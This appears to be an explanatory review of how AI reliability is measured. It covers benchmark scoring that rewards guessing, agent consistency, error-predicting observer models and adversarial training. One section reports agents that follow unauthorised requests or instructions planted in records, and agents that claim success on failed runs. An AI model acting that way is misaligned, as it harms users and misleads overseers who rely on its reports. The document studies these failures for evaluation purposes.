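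Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. Under accuracy scoring, its expected score is 0.4 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. If a wrong answer is scored −3 instead of 0, the expected score for guessing is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should abstain.

More generally, let p be the chance of being right and L the penalty for an error. The expected score for guessing is p − (1 − p)L. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, one chooses the penalty that makes this score zero when p = t:

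t − (1 − t)L = 0, so L = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3 points, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists 2 points for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula and the 2026 paper both give 3. Accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is 0, and a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

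Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

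They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to these established benchmarks and stating it in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They tested this on SimpleQA with four models from 2025. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results. The share of wrong answers is the score without a penalty minus the score with a 1-point penalty.

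| | Right / wrong | Right / wrong, with consistency check | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if the question also states this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The consistency check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the check.

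Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last by accuracy but second when each wrong answer lost a point, although the three lowest scores were close together. By default, it declined to answer about a third of the questions. Telling the models to guess if unsure raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, but GPT-5's only from 49% to 50%, so most of the original gap between them came from how willing they were to guess. When the models were told about the 1-point penalty, all four scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.5 was last again.

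Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

With stated penalties, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But at a penalty of zero, Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the improvement in accuracy came from a different procedure. They also note that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so good results under stated penalties may not carry over to ordinary use.

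The experiment shows that accuracy scoring can favour the version of a model that guesses more, but not how much this has affected the way developers train models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes of hallucination, but do not separate their effects experimentally.

### False statements from accurate training data

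Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining leads models to give wrong answers, even if every statement in the training data is true.

Suppose a test set contains true statements from the training distribution and random false ones in equal parts. One can use the model to sort them by calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Let V be the number of possible valid ones. The rate at which the model generates false statements then satisfies

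error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The factor of 2 comes from the false statements above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/E in the model but only 1/(2E) in the test set, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the sorting error. True statements below the threshold lead to errors in another way. If δ is small, the model gives about the right total probability to all statements below the threshold. The true ones can have a combined probability of at most V/E, so the rest must go to false statements.

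Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person predicts the date, and 364 of the possible answers are wrong. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many times.

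A small δ is a weak form of calibration, so a calibrated pretrained model has to make such errors. But δ measures how closely the model's text matches the training distribution, not confidence in particular answers. A model that has learned to abstain can depart from that distribution and still be calibrated in the sense used for classifiers.

Abstaining correctly can also be easier than answering correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

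### Earlier models that avoided fewer questions

In an earlier generation of models, accuracy rose while one part of reliability fell. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, each with 15 phrasings of the instructions. The researchers counted avoidant responses separately from correct and incorrect ones.

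Models with further training, for example to follow instructions, gave more correct answers than raw models, but also more incorrect ones because they avoided fewer questions. Some of the raw models' avoidance was accidental, since text that didn't answer the question at all also counted as avoidance. Users can see that such text is useless, but people who checked the models' answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

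The models were also not reliable enough, even on the easiest questions, for users to safely stop checking their answers. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. However, the larger and further-trained models gave more stable results when questions were reworded, so reliability did not fall in every respect.

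Abstention rates rose and fell across later models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason before answering, left more questions unanswered than gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini. The later o4-mini also reasons but answered almost everything, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions. Developers can apparently change how often a model abstains without affecting its accuracy much.

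### Success once and success every time

Accuracy can hide inconsistency as well as guessing. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and its runs are independent. Over four runs of a task, the chances are:

- at least one success: 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%
- four successes: 0.8⁴ = 41.0%

Researchers call these measures pass@4 and pass^4. Pass@4 is useful when a test can pick out the successful attempt, as with some computer programs. Pass^4 matters more when every run has consequences, as when an agent issues refunds.

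Another agent might solve the same 80% of tasks every time and always fail on the other 20%. Its accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 80%. This agent is easier to rely on, because one trial of a task reveals whether it can do that task.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and computed twelve measures in four groups.

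| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Variation between runs in outcome, types of action, order of actions and resources used |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | ECE, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | Frequency and severity of rule violations |

The consistency score for outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 0.36 for an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task, and 1 for an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

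The overall reliability score averages the first three groups, using the Brier score to measure predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved substantially. The increase was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Even this small rise may partly reflect higher accuracy. A more accurate agent can get a better Brier score even if its confidence doesn't separate successes from failures any better, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy.

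Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency remained low. AUROC generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models scored lower than earlier ones. Most agents handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Small models may also score as consistent because they fail more tasks on every run, which counts as consistency.

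The study used only one software setup for each benchmark, and its τ-bench airline sample was small. It kept 26 of the 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Comparing results on the full set with results on the 26 correct tasks showed that such errors can make agents look overconfident. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task is marked as failing, so its justified confidence is scored as overconfidence.

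Single runs can also mislead people choosing a model for a particular job. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessments, with three runs each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on one or more runs, so anyone who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best.

Chances also multiply within a run, so if a task has H steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and any mistake fails the task, the success rate is r^H. At 99% per step, that is 85% for 16 steps and 37% for 100. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on following a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of trials with 8 steps but only 13% with 16, a much steeper fall than the formula predicts. The paper's projections to real workloads deserve little weight, because it reports an average r of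 0.61 and projects 42% success after 8 steps, while the formula gives 2%.

### Agents among everyday hazards

Lia and Dipta's September 2026 study also tested whether agents could still complete the same tasks when other people or faulty software got in the way. They added up to four hazards to each task:

- a message from someone else asks for a change that only the user may authorise
- text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated
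- a request calls for changes in an app that the task doesn't involve
- a tool reports an error without revealing whether the action went through

For example, a user asks the agent to set a particular new password, and an email from a friend says to use a different one. The correct result is the same with or without the hazards.

When each task included all the hazards that applied to it, average success across the 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. For the five most accurate models, it fell from 92.9% to 46.3%.

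| | Success, no hazards | Success, all hazards | Failed runs that claimed success, no hazards | Failed runs that claimed success, all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 29.5% | 71% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 45.8% | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | 67% | 77% |

The strongest models lost the most in percentage points, as Lia and Dipta stress, but not as a share of their original success rate. The five strongest lost 46.7 points, about half of their original rate, while the five weakest lost 24.5 points, about 56% of theirs. Stronger agents also read more of the messages that contained the hazards, so they had more opportunities to be misled. The results don't show that progress has made agents less robust, but they do show that a high score without hazards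 is a poor guide to success with them. When hazards were added, GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth place to first, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from joint third to eighth.

Lia and Dipta separated lost capability from lost consistency in the 13 models that attempted every task four times. They counted a task as lost capability if the model no longer solved it in any attempt, and as lost consistency if the model still solved it in some attempts. Every model lost more capability than consistency.

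GPT-5.6 Sol lost much of both, solving 44% of tasks at least once and about 17% every time when hazards were present. The gap between these figures was 27 points, up from 9 without hazards. If every run had independently had the same 29.5% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 75% of tasks at least once and fewer than 1% every time. Much of its failure was therefore tied to particular tasks, so rerunning the agent would often have produced another failure.

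"Capability" has a narrow meaning here. An agent that obeys the friend's email in all four attempts can still change a password, but it consistently makes the wrong change, so comparing its runs would not expose the mistake. Unauthorised requests from other people were the most damaging hazard. When these were the only hazard, the models lost an average of 42% of their earlier successes, compared with 10% for unrelated instructions in records.

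The agents' reports also became much less useful. Assuming Gemini 3.8 Flash reported success on every run that did succeed, its claims of success were true about 96% of the time without hazards and 30% of the time with them. For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives 94% and 77%.

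## Observers that predict a frozen classifier's mistakes

In Lia and Dipta's tests, the agent that failed a task also wrote the report claiming success. Engineers can instead train a separate model, called an observer, to assess the main network's answers. When that network is a classifier, they first train it as usual and freeze its weights. They then run it on labelled examples, compare its answers with the labels, and train the observer to predict how trustworthy each answer is from the classifier's input, internal activations or output. Once trained, the observer scores new answers without needing labels. Researchers have used the same method for ObsNet, which monitors a network that labels street scenes, and for probes that take a language model's activations as input.

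The second stage cannot change the classifier's accuracy, because it trains only the observer's weights. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, and the logits depend only on the input and the classifier's own weights. Engineers do have to prevent some indirect changes, such as drift in the running averages kept by batch normalisation, which can occur during further training even when the weights are frozen. Running the classifier in evaluation mode keeps these averages constant.

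The system's behaviour changes once someone acts on the observer's scores. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 cases right, and the observer's scores send 20 cases to a person. The classifier had 13 of these right and 7 wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but it is right on 77 of the remaining 80 cases, or about 96%. If the person gets 19 of the 20 right, together they get 96 cases right, but if the person gets only 12 right, the total is 89, one fewer than the classifier alone.

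### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues' observer, ConfidNet, learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, because the largest softmax probability is often high for wrong answers too.

Suppose a three-class network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second class is the true one. The softmax confidence is 0.6, but the true class probability is 0.3. If the first class were the true one, both would be 0.6.

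With K classes, the true class probability gives two guarantees:

- Above 1/2, the answer is right, because the other classes share less than 1/2 and none of them can be larger.
- Below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the K probabilities average 1/K, so some other class must be above it.

In the example, 0.3 is below 1/3, so the answer must be wrong. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the answer can be right or wrong. If the true class has a probability of 0.4, the answer is right when the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong when they have 0.5 and 0.1. With 1,000 classes, this range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found that the true class probabilities of right and wrong answers overlap little in practice.

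The guarantees need the label, which is available only in training. ConfidNet's output is an estimate, and an estimate above 1/2 guarantees nothing.

ConfidNet learns by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the true class probability. The best possible estimate is therefore the average true class probability over all images with the same features. If p(k) is the classifier's probability for class k and q(k) is the actual share of those images that belong to class k, this average is

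q(1)p(1) + … + q(K)p(K)

If the classifier's probabilities in the example are correct, so that q equals p, the best estimate is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If 60% of such images belong to the second class and 30% to the first, the best estimate falls to 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.37, but softmax confidence is still 0.6.

It follows from this formula that ConfidNet's score is not the chance that the answer is right, which is 0.6 in the first case, so the score must be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. It also follows that when the classifier's probabilities are all correct, the best estimate depends only on those probabilities. An observer of this kind can therefore add information only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong and the error can be detected from the classifier's features.

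### Architecture and results

ConfidNet passes the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer through five fully connected layers, and a final function maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Corbière and colleagues first trained only these new layers. They then copied the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tuned the copy for the observer, while the original still produced the answers. This second step raised their main measure of error detection by one to two percentage points.

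Adding more layers to ConfidNet did not help, according to *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on the method.

The table compares ConfidNet with softmax confidence on the same classifiers. MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN contains house numbers. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the right ones.

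| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Wrong answers passed, softmax | Wrong answers passed, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (small convolutional network) | 0.986 | 0.988 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.934 | 31.3% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 47.5% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 67.9% | 63.0% |

ConfidNet did better on every dataset, but the gains were small. The MNIST classifier made 90 errors on the 10,000 test images, so the drop from 5.6% to 3.3% means that three errors passed instead of five. On CIFAR-10, about 20 fewer of the 781 errors passed.

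On the two CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet's lead over Monte Carlo dropout was smaller still. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times, switching off random units each time, and averages the probabilities, while ConfidNet needs only one pass. On CIFAR-10, both methods had an AUROC of 0.921.

### Too few errors to learn from

An observer learns to recognise mistakes from examples, and an accurate classifier makes few mistakes to learn from. The shortage is worst on the classifier's own training images, many of which it has memorised. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier correctly classified 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out images.

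Classifiers make errors on a larger share of held-out images than training images, but there are fewer held-out images. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data. For CIFAR-100, that tenth has about 1,700 errors among 5,000 images, compared with about 2,000 among the 45,000 training images, and the two versions of ConfidNet performed almost equally well. For MNIST, the held-out tenth has fewer than 180 errors among 6,000 images. Using it instead of the training images lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 57.3% to 33.4% for the simplest classifier. This area is higher when more of the flagged answers are really wrong. A larger held-out set would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

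The choice of training target can partly make up for the shortage of errors. An observer trained only on "right" and "wrong" labels gets the same label for a correct answer with a probability of 0.51 as for one with 0.99. Using the true class probability as the target distinguishes them, so correct answers also carry information about which images are difficult. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives this as the likely reason the target helps when errors are scarce. On CIFAR-10, this target gave an area under the curve for errors of 49.9%, compared with 48.0% for right-or-wrong labels.

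Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing the true class probability by the largest probability. This ratio separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, because it is 1 for every right answer and below 1 for every wrong one (0.5 in the three-class example). But it gives all right answers the same target again, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than the plain probability, at 48.8%. It did better on street scenes, where every pixel counts as an example and there are many errors.

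In *Confidence estimation of DNN predictions for on-board applications*, Dublé, De Vieilleville and colleagues (2023) attached ConfidNet to two frozen classifiers of satellite images. One sorted 30,032 Sentinel-1 radar images of the ocean into ten kinds of geophysical phenomena. The other detected ships in small optical images from Sentinel-2. Both had been more than 95% accurate, but they were only around 70% accurate on the harder data that the team used for the observers, so there were plenty of errors to predict.

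Dublé and colleagues found ConfidNet easy to train when the data contained enough failures. They tried 21 versions, with 4,000 to 2.5 million parameters, and many of the smaller ones did about as well as the larger, which matters for a satellite's onboard computer. Harder data can also let an observer score well just by recognising where an image came from, if nearly all the errors come from one source. The team checked for this and reported that ConfidNet generalised beyond it, but their conference abstract gives no error-ranking figures and no comparison with softmax confidence.

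### Observers that trusted nearly everything on ImageNet

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, tried the method on ImageNet. Their main classifier, a vision transformer, correctly classified 83.9% of the 50,000 validation images. The observer started as a copy of the same network with a new last layer and learned from the 1.2 million training images.

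They compared several losses. Focal loss is a version of log loss that gives less weight to examples the model being trained already gets right. The class-balanced versions give more weight to the rarer outcome, here the classifier's errors.

| Observer's loss | AUROC | Right answers trusted | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.516 | 99.99% | 0.02% |
| Focal loss | 0.524 | 99.15% | 1.35% |
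| ConfidNet's loss | 0.601 | 99.73% | 0.00% |
| Class-balanced log loss | 0.656 | 99.81% | 0.91% |
| Class-balanced focal loss | 0.695 | 99.36% | 2.80% |
| Steep slope loss | 0.737 | 87.52% | 38.27% |

The first three observers trusted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Luo and colleagues attribute this to how few errors there were and how hard it is to tell them from right answers on such varied images. An observer that trusts everything is right 83.9% of the time, so it can greatly lower its loss without learning to recognize errors. The observers also trained on each image only once, and longer training might have helped.

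The zero for ConfidNet's loss is partly due to the choice of threshold. Luo and colleagues counted an answer as flagged only if the estimated true class probability was below 1/K, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. ConfidNet also flagged none of the errors on CIFAR-10 by this rule, but its AUROC there was 0.921, so a higher threshold would have caught many of them. The AUROC on ImageNet is better evidence of failure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The observer trained with log loss scored 0.516, hardly better than chance.

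The steep slope loss punishes trust in wrong answers more heavily. The observer computes a number z, which is positive if it trusts the answer and negative if it doesn't. With the signs that match the description by Luo and colleagues, the loss is

right answer: exp(−a·z/(1 + |z|)) − exp(−a)

wrong answer: exp(b·z/(1 + |z|)) − exp(−b)

Each part falls to zero as z moves far in the correct direction. The constants a and b set how steeply the loss rises in the other direction. For the vision transformer, Luo and colleagues used a = 1 and b = 3. With these values, the loss is about 20 for complete trust in a wrong answer and about 2.4 for complete distrust of a right one. At z = 3, the loss for a wrong answer is 9.4, compared with 3.0 under log loss.

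The observer with this loss flagged about 3,100 of the classifier's 8,050 errors, along with about 5,200 correct answers. Of the answers it did not flag, 11.9% were wrong, compared with 16.1% of all answers. Much of the improvement in ranking seems to come from giving errors more weight, because the class-balanced losses also raised AUROC considerably. Observers trained with those losses still flagged few errors, but their thresholds could be moved to flag more.

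The quality of the observer mattered more than the number of errors the classifier made. When a vision transformer observed a 50-layer ResNet, which was wrong on 31.3% of the images, AUROC was 0.743, almost the same as before. When the ResNet observed the vision transformer, AUROC was only 0.643.

The ranking partly held up under large changes in the images. When Luo and colleagues altered the style of the validation images, the classifier's accuracy fell to 15.9%. The log-loss observer still classified nearly every answer as trustworthy. The steep slope observer flagged 81.2% of the wrong answers, but it also flagged more than half of the right ones, and its AUROC fell to 0.677.

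Luo and colleagues did not report how well plain softmax confidence did on ImageNet, but other studies suggest that it would have done better than their steep slope observer. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, tested a vision transformer with a similar accuracy, 83.3%. They rejected the 16.7% of answers with the lowest confidence, and 9.4% of the remaining answers were wrong. The steep slope observer rejected 16.6%, and 11.9% of the remaining answers were wrong. The best of the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested had a softmax AUROC of 0.885, far above the observer's 0.737. The classifiers and test images were not identical, but the gaps are large. The steep slope loss improved on other observers, but probably not on the classifier's own softmax confidence.

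### Estimating accuracy on new data

An observer that ranks answers no better than softmax confidence can still help estimate a classifier's accuracy on a user's own unlabelled data. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring*, built an observer for this purpose. It takes only the classifier's softmax probabilities as input, so a user doesn't need access to the classifier's weights or training data.

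Twenty small monitor networks were first trained on a related public dataset to predict whether each of the classifier's answers was right. The 1% of the user's images on which the monitors were least certain were then labelled and used to retrain the monitors' last layers. The estimated accuracy is the share of answers that a monitor predicts are right, averaged over the 20 monitors.

The table shows the results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 and STL-10 are other collections of photographs in ten classes, and the researchers altered the adversarial images to cause errors.

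| Images | True accuracy | Monitors' estimate | Average softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.1% | 97.6% |
| CINIC-10 | 76.2% | 76.9% | 94.4% |
| STL-10 | 63.0% | 63.4% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial | 37.8% | 38.7% | 78.8% |

Average confidence fell much less than accuracy did, while the monitors' estimates were within one percentage point of the true accuracy every time. Labelling a random 1% of the images gave much less precise estimates, which ranged from 52.7% to 73.8% over 100 attempts on STL-10.

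On these images, the monitors still told right answers from wrong ones about as well as softmax confidence did. A monitor can estimate overall accuracy well while misjudging many individual answers, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose a classifier is right on 60 of 100 images. If a monitor accepts 12 of its wrong answers and rejects 12 of its right ones, it estimates the accuracy at exactly 60%, although it has misjudged 24 answers. On traffic signs, the monitors ranked answers somewhat better than softmax confidence in most tests. Shao and colleagues had pre-trained them on one of those test sets, so the gain on that set is weak evidence.

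### The comparison with softmax confidence

The most serious challenge to observers comes from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared ConfidNet and many other confidence scores on six image datasets and found that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of conditions.

Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. The table gives it as errors per 1,000 answers, so lower is better. iWildCam contains images from automatic wildlife cameras, BREEDS groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes, and CAMELYON contains tissue slides with and without tumours.

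| Test set | Softmax | ConfidNet | Softmax, 50 dropout passes | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 | 0.891 | 0.708 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.30 | 7.79 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.929 | 0.929 |

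ConfidNet failed badly on iWildCam, halved the softmax figure on CAMELYON, and was close to it on the other datasets. Its advantage on CAMELYON mostly disappeared on slides from a hospital outside the training data, where its AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.712 for softmax.

The CIFAR-100 result is better for ConfidNet than it looks, because Jaeger and colleagues let each method use whichever classifier suited it best, trained with or without dropout. Softmax confidence used a classifier with 75.1% accuracy, and ConfidNet used one with 73.3%. They also report softmax confidence for a classifier with 73.3% accuracy, where it had 77.4 errors per 1,000, compared with ConfidNet's 72.7. Softmax confidence with the more accurate classifier is the better choice for someone who can still decide how to train the classifier, but ConfidNet would have helped someone whose classifier was already frozen.

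With classifiers matched in this way, ConfidNet beat plain softmax confidence on four of the six test sets, though by a negligible margin on SVHN. Softmax confidence averaged over 50 dropout passes beat ConfidNet on every set except CAMELYON. But that method takes 50 times as much computation, needs a classifier with dropout layers, and can change the classifier's answers, which an observer doesn't do.

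Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding makes softmax confidence look worse than it is in some comparisons. If the top logit is more than about 17 above the others, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so all such answers tie even though their logits differ. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit. An observer compared with the 32-bit figure could seem to improve AUROC by 0.09 without using any new information. The effect was tiny for the convolutional networks, so it doesn't explain ConfidNet's original gains.

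The benchmark tested ConfidNet only on convolutional networks. It therefore leaves open whether a good observer could help a modern vision transformer.

### Replies and later results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly repeat the benchmark's conclusion. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the largest softmax probability remains the best score across many datasets and architectures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones based on the softmax or logits, but also cites a medical benchmark under distribution shift in which no score was consistently best. Both statements summarize earlier studies, so they add little independent evidence.

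Some new evidence also favors softmax confidence. Gogulapati combined softmax confidence and entropy with a measure of distance between internal features. The distance alone helped predict errors, but less well than confidence did, and adding it made error detection worse in the study's single training run. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes a similar result for classifiers trained together with a component that decides when to abstain. Softmax confidence gave better decisions about when to abstain than that component did. Those classifiers were not frozen, so the result is only indirect evidence about observers.

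The argument for observers is that they can use information the last layer discards. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that softmax confidence depends only on the logits, one per class, while the features behind them usually have many more dimensions. If a CIFAR-10 classifier has 512 features and 10 logits, its last layer ignores at least 502 independent directions in feature space. Two images that differ only in those directions get identical probabilities, so no function of the softmax output can rank one as more likely to be misclassified. An observer that takes the features as input can do so if the ignored directions carry information about errors.

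Whether a classifier's features contain information about its mistakes that the softmax lacks depends on the data. ConfidNet's results on CAMELYON suggest that features can contain a good deal of extra information, but its results on iWildCam show that an observer can fail to extract even what the softmax already provides. Researchers are still adjusting the method. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), for example, applies it to music recordings, with a frozen classifier and a modified version of ConfidNet's target.

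Softmax confidence is also a stronger baseline now than it was in these tests. The ConfidNet and steep slope loss studies and the benchmark all predate the rescaled logit score of Cattelan and Silva, which often improved error ranking by fitting a single number. An observer for a frozen classifier would have to beat that score too to be worth training.

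## A street-scene network, retrained or observed

Driving systems often use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, building or pedestrian to each pixel of a camera image. The list of classes is fixed, so if it doesn't include cows, the network mislabels every pixel of a cow on the road. Engineers can retrain the network so that unusual inputs affect it less, or add an observer that shows where its labels are probably wrong.

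Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, tried both with the same training material, street images altered slightly to make the segmentation network fail. In one experiment they trained the segmentation network itself on the altered images. In the other they froze it and used the altered images to train an observer, ObsNet. They used three datasets whose test images contain objects that are missing from the training images:

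- CamVid, with 367 training images and 233 test images, into each of which they pasted an animal
- StreetHazards, with 5,125 training and 1,500 test images from a driving simulator, where the unknown objects include dinosaurs and helicopters
- BDD Anomaly, with 6,688 training and 361 test photographs, where the unknown objects are motorcycles and trains

A common measure of segmentation accuracy is the mean overlap, across all classes, between the network's labels and the true labels. The overlap for a class is the number of pixels that have that class in both sets of labels, divided by the number that have it in at least one. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network labels 100 pixels "car", 80 of them correctly, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%.

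| Dataset | Mean overlap, ordinary training | Mean overlap, retrained | Pixels right, ordinary training | Pixels right, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 49.6% | 41.6% | 81.8% | 73.9% |
| StreetHazards | 44.3% | 37.8% | 87.9% | 85.1% |
| BDD Anomaly | 42.9% | 41.5% | 87.0% | 85.9% |

On StreetHazards, mean overlap fell by 6.5 points, but the share of correct pixels fell by only 2.8. Mean overlap weights every class equally, so the losses were probably largest in classes that cover few pixels.

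The size of the alterations doesn't fully explain the differences between datasets. The alterations were 20 times as large on CamVid as on the other two, and accuracy fell most on CamVid, but it fell nearly as much on StreetHazards with the small alterations. Besnier and colleagues report no figure for the robustness gained, so their experiment shows only the accuracy lost through retraining.

### Why robust training can lower accuracy

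An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error. Researchers usually limit how far each pixel may change. A limit of 8/255, for example, allows a change of up to 8 levels on a 256-level brightness scale. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still gets right when an attacker may choose any change within the limit. Researchers estimate it with the strongest attacks they have.

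Adversarial training repeats two steps. It searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on each training image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The aim is to minimise

average over training images of [max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

where x is the image and y its true label.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy networks lose on CIFAR-10 when they are trained to resist adversarial changes to images. They trained a separate robust network for each limit on the size of those changes.

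| Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, robust training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

Including unaltered images in half of each training batch raised clean accuracy at the 8/255 limit to 84.7%, but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

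Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training could improve clean accuracy when they had only a few training images, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data. With more images, robust training reduced clean accuracy. This suggested that a shortage of data did not fully explain the loss, and they constructed a toy problem in which the loss remains even with unlimited data.

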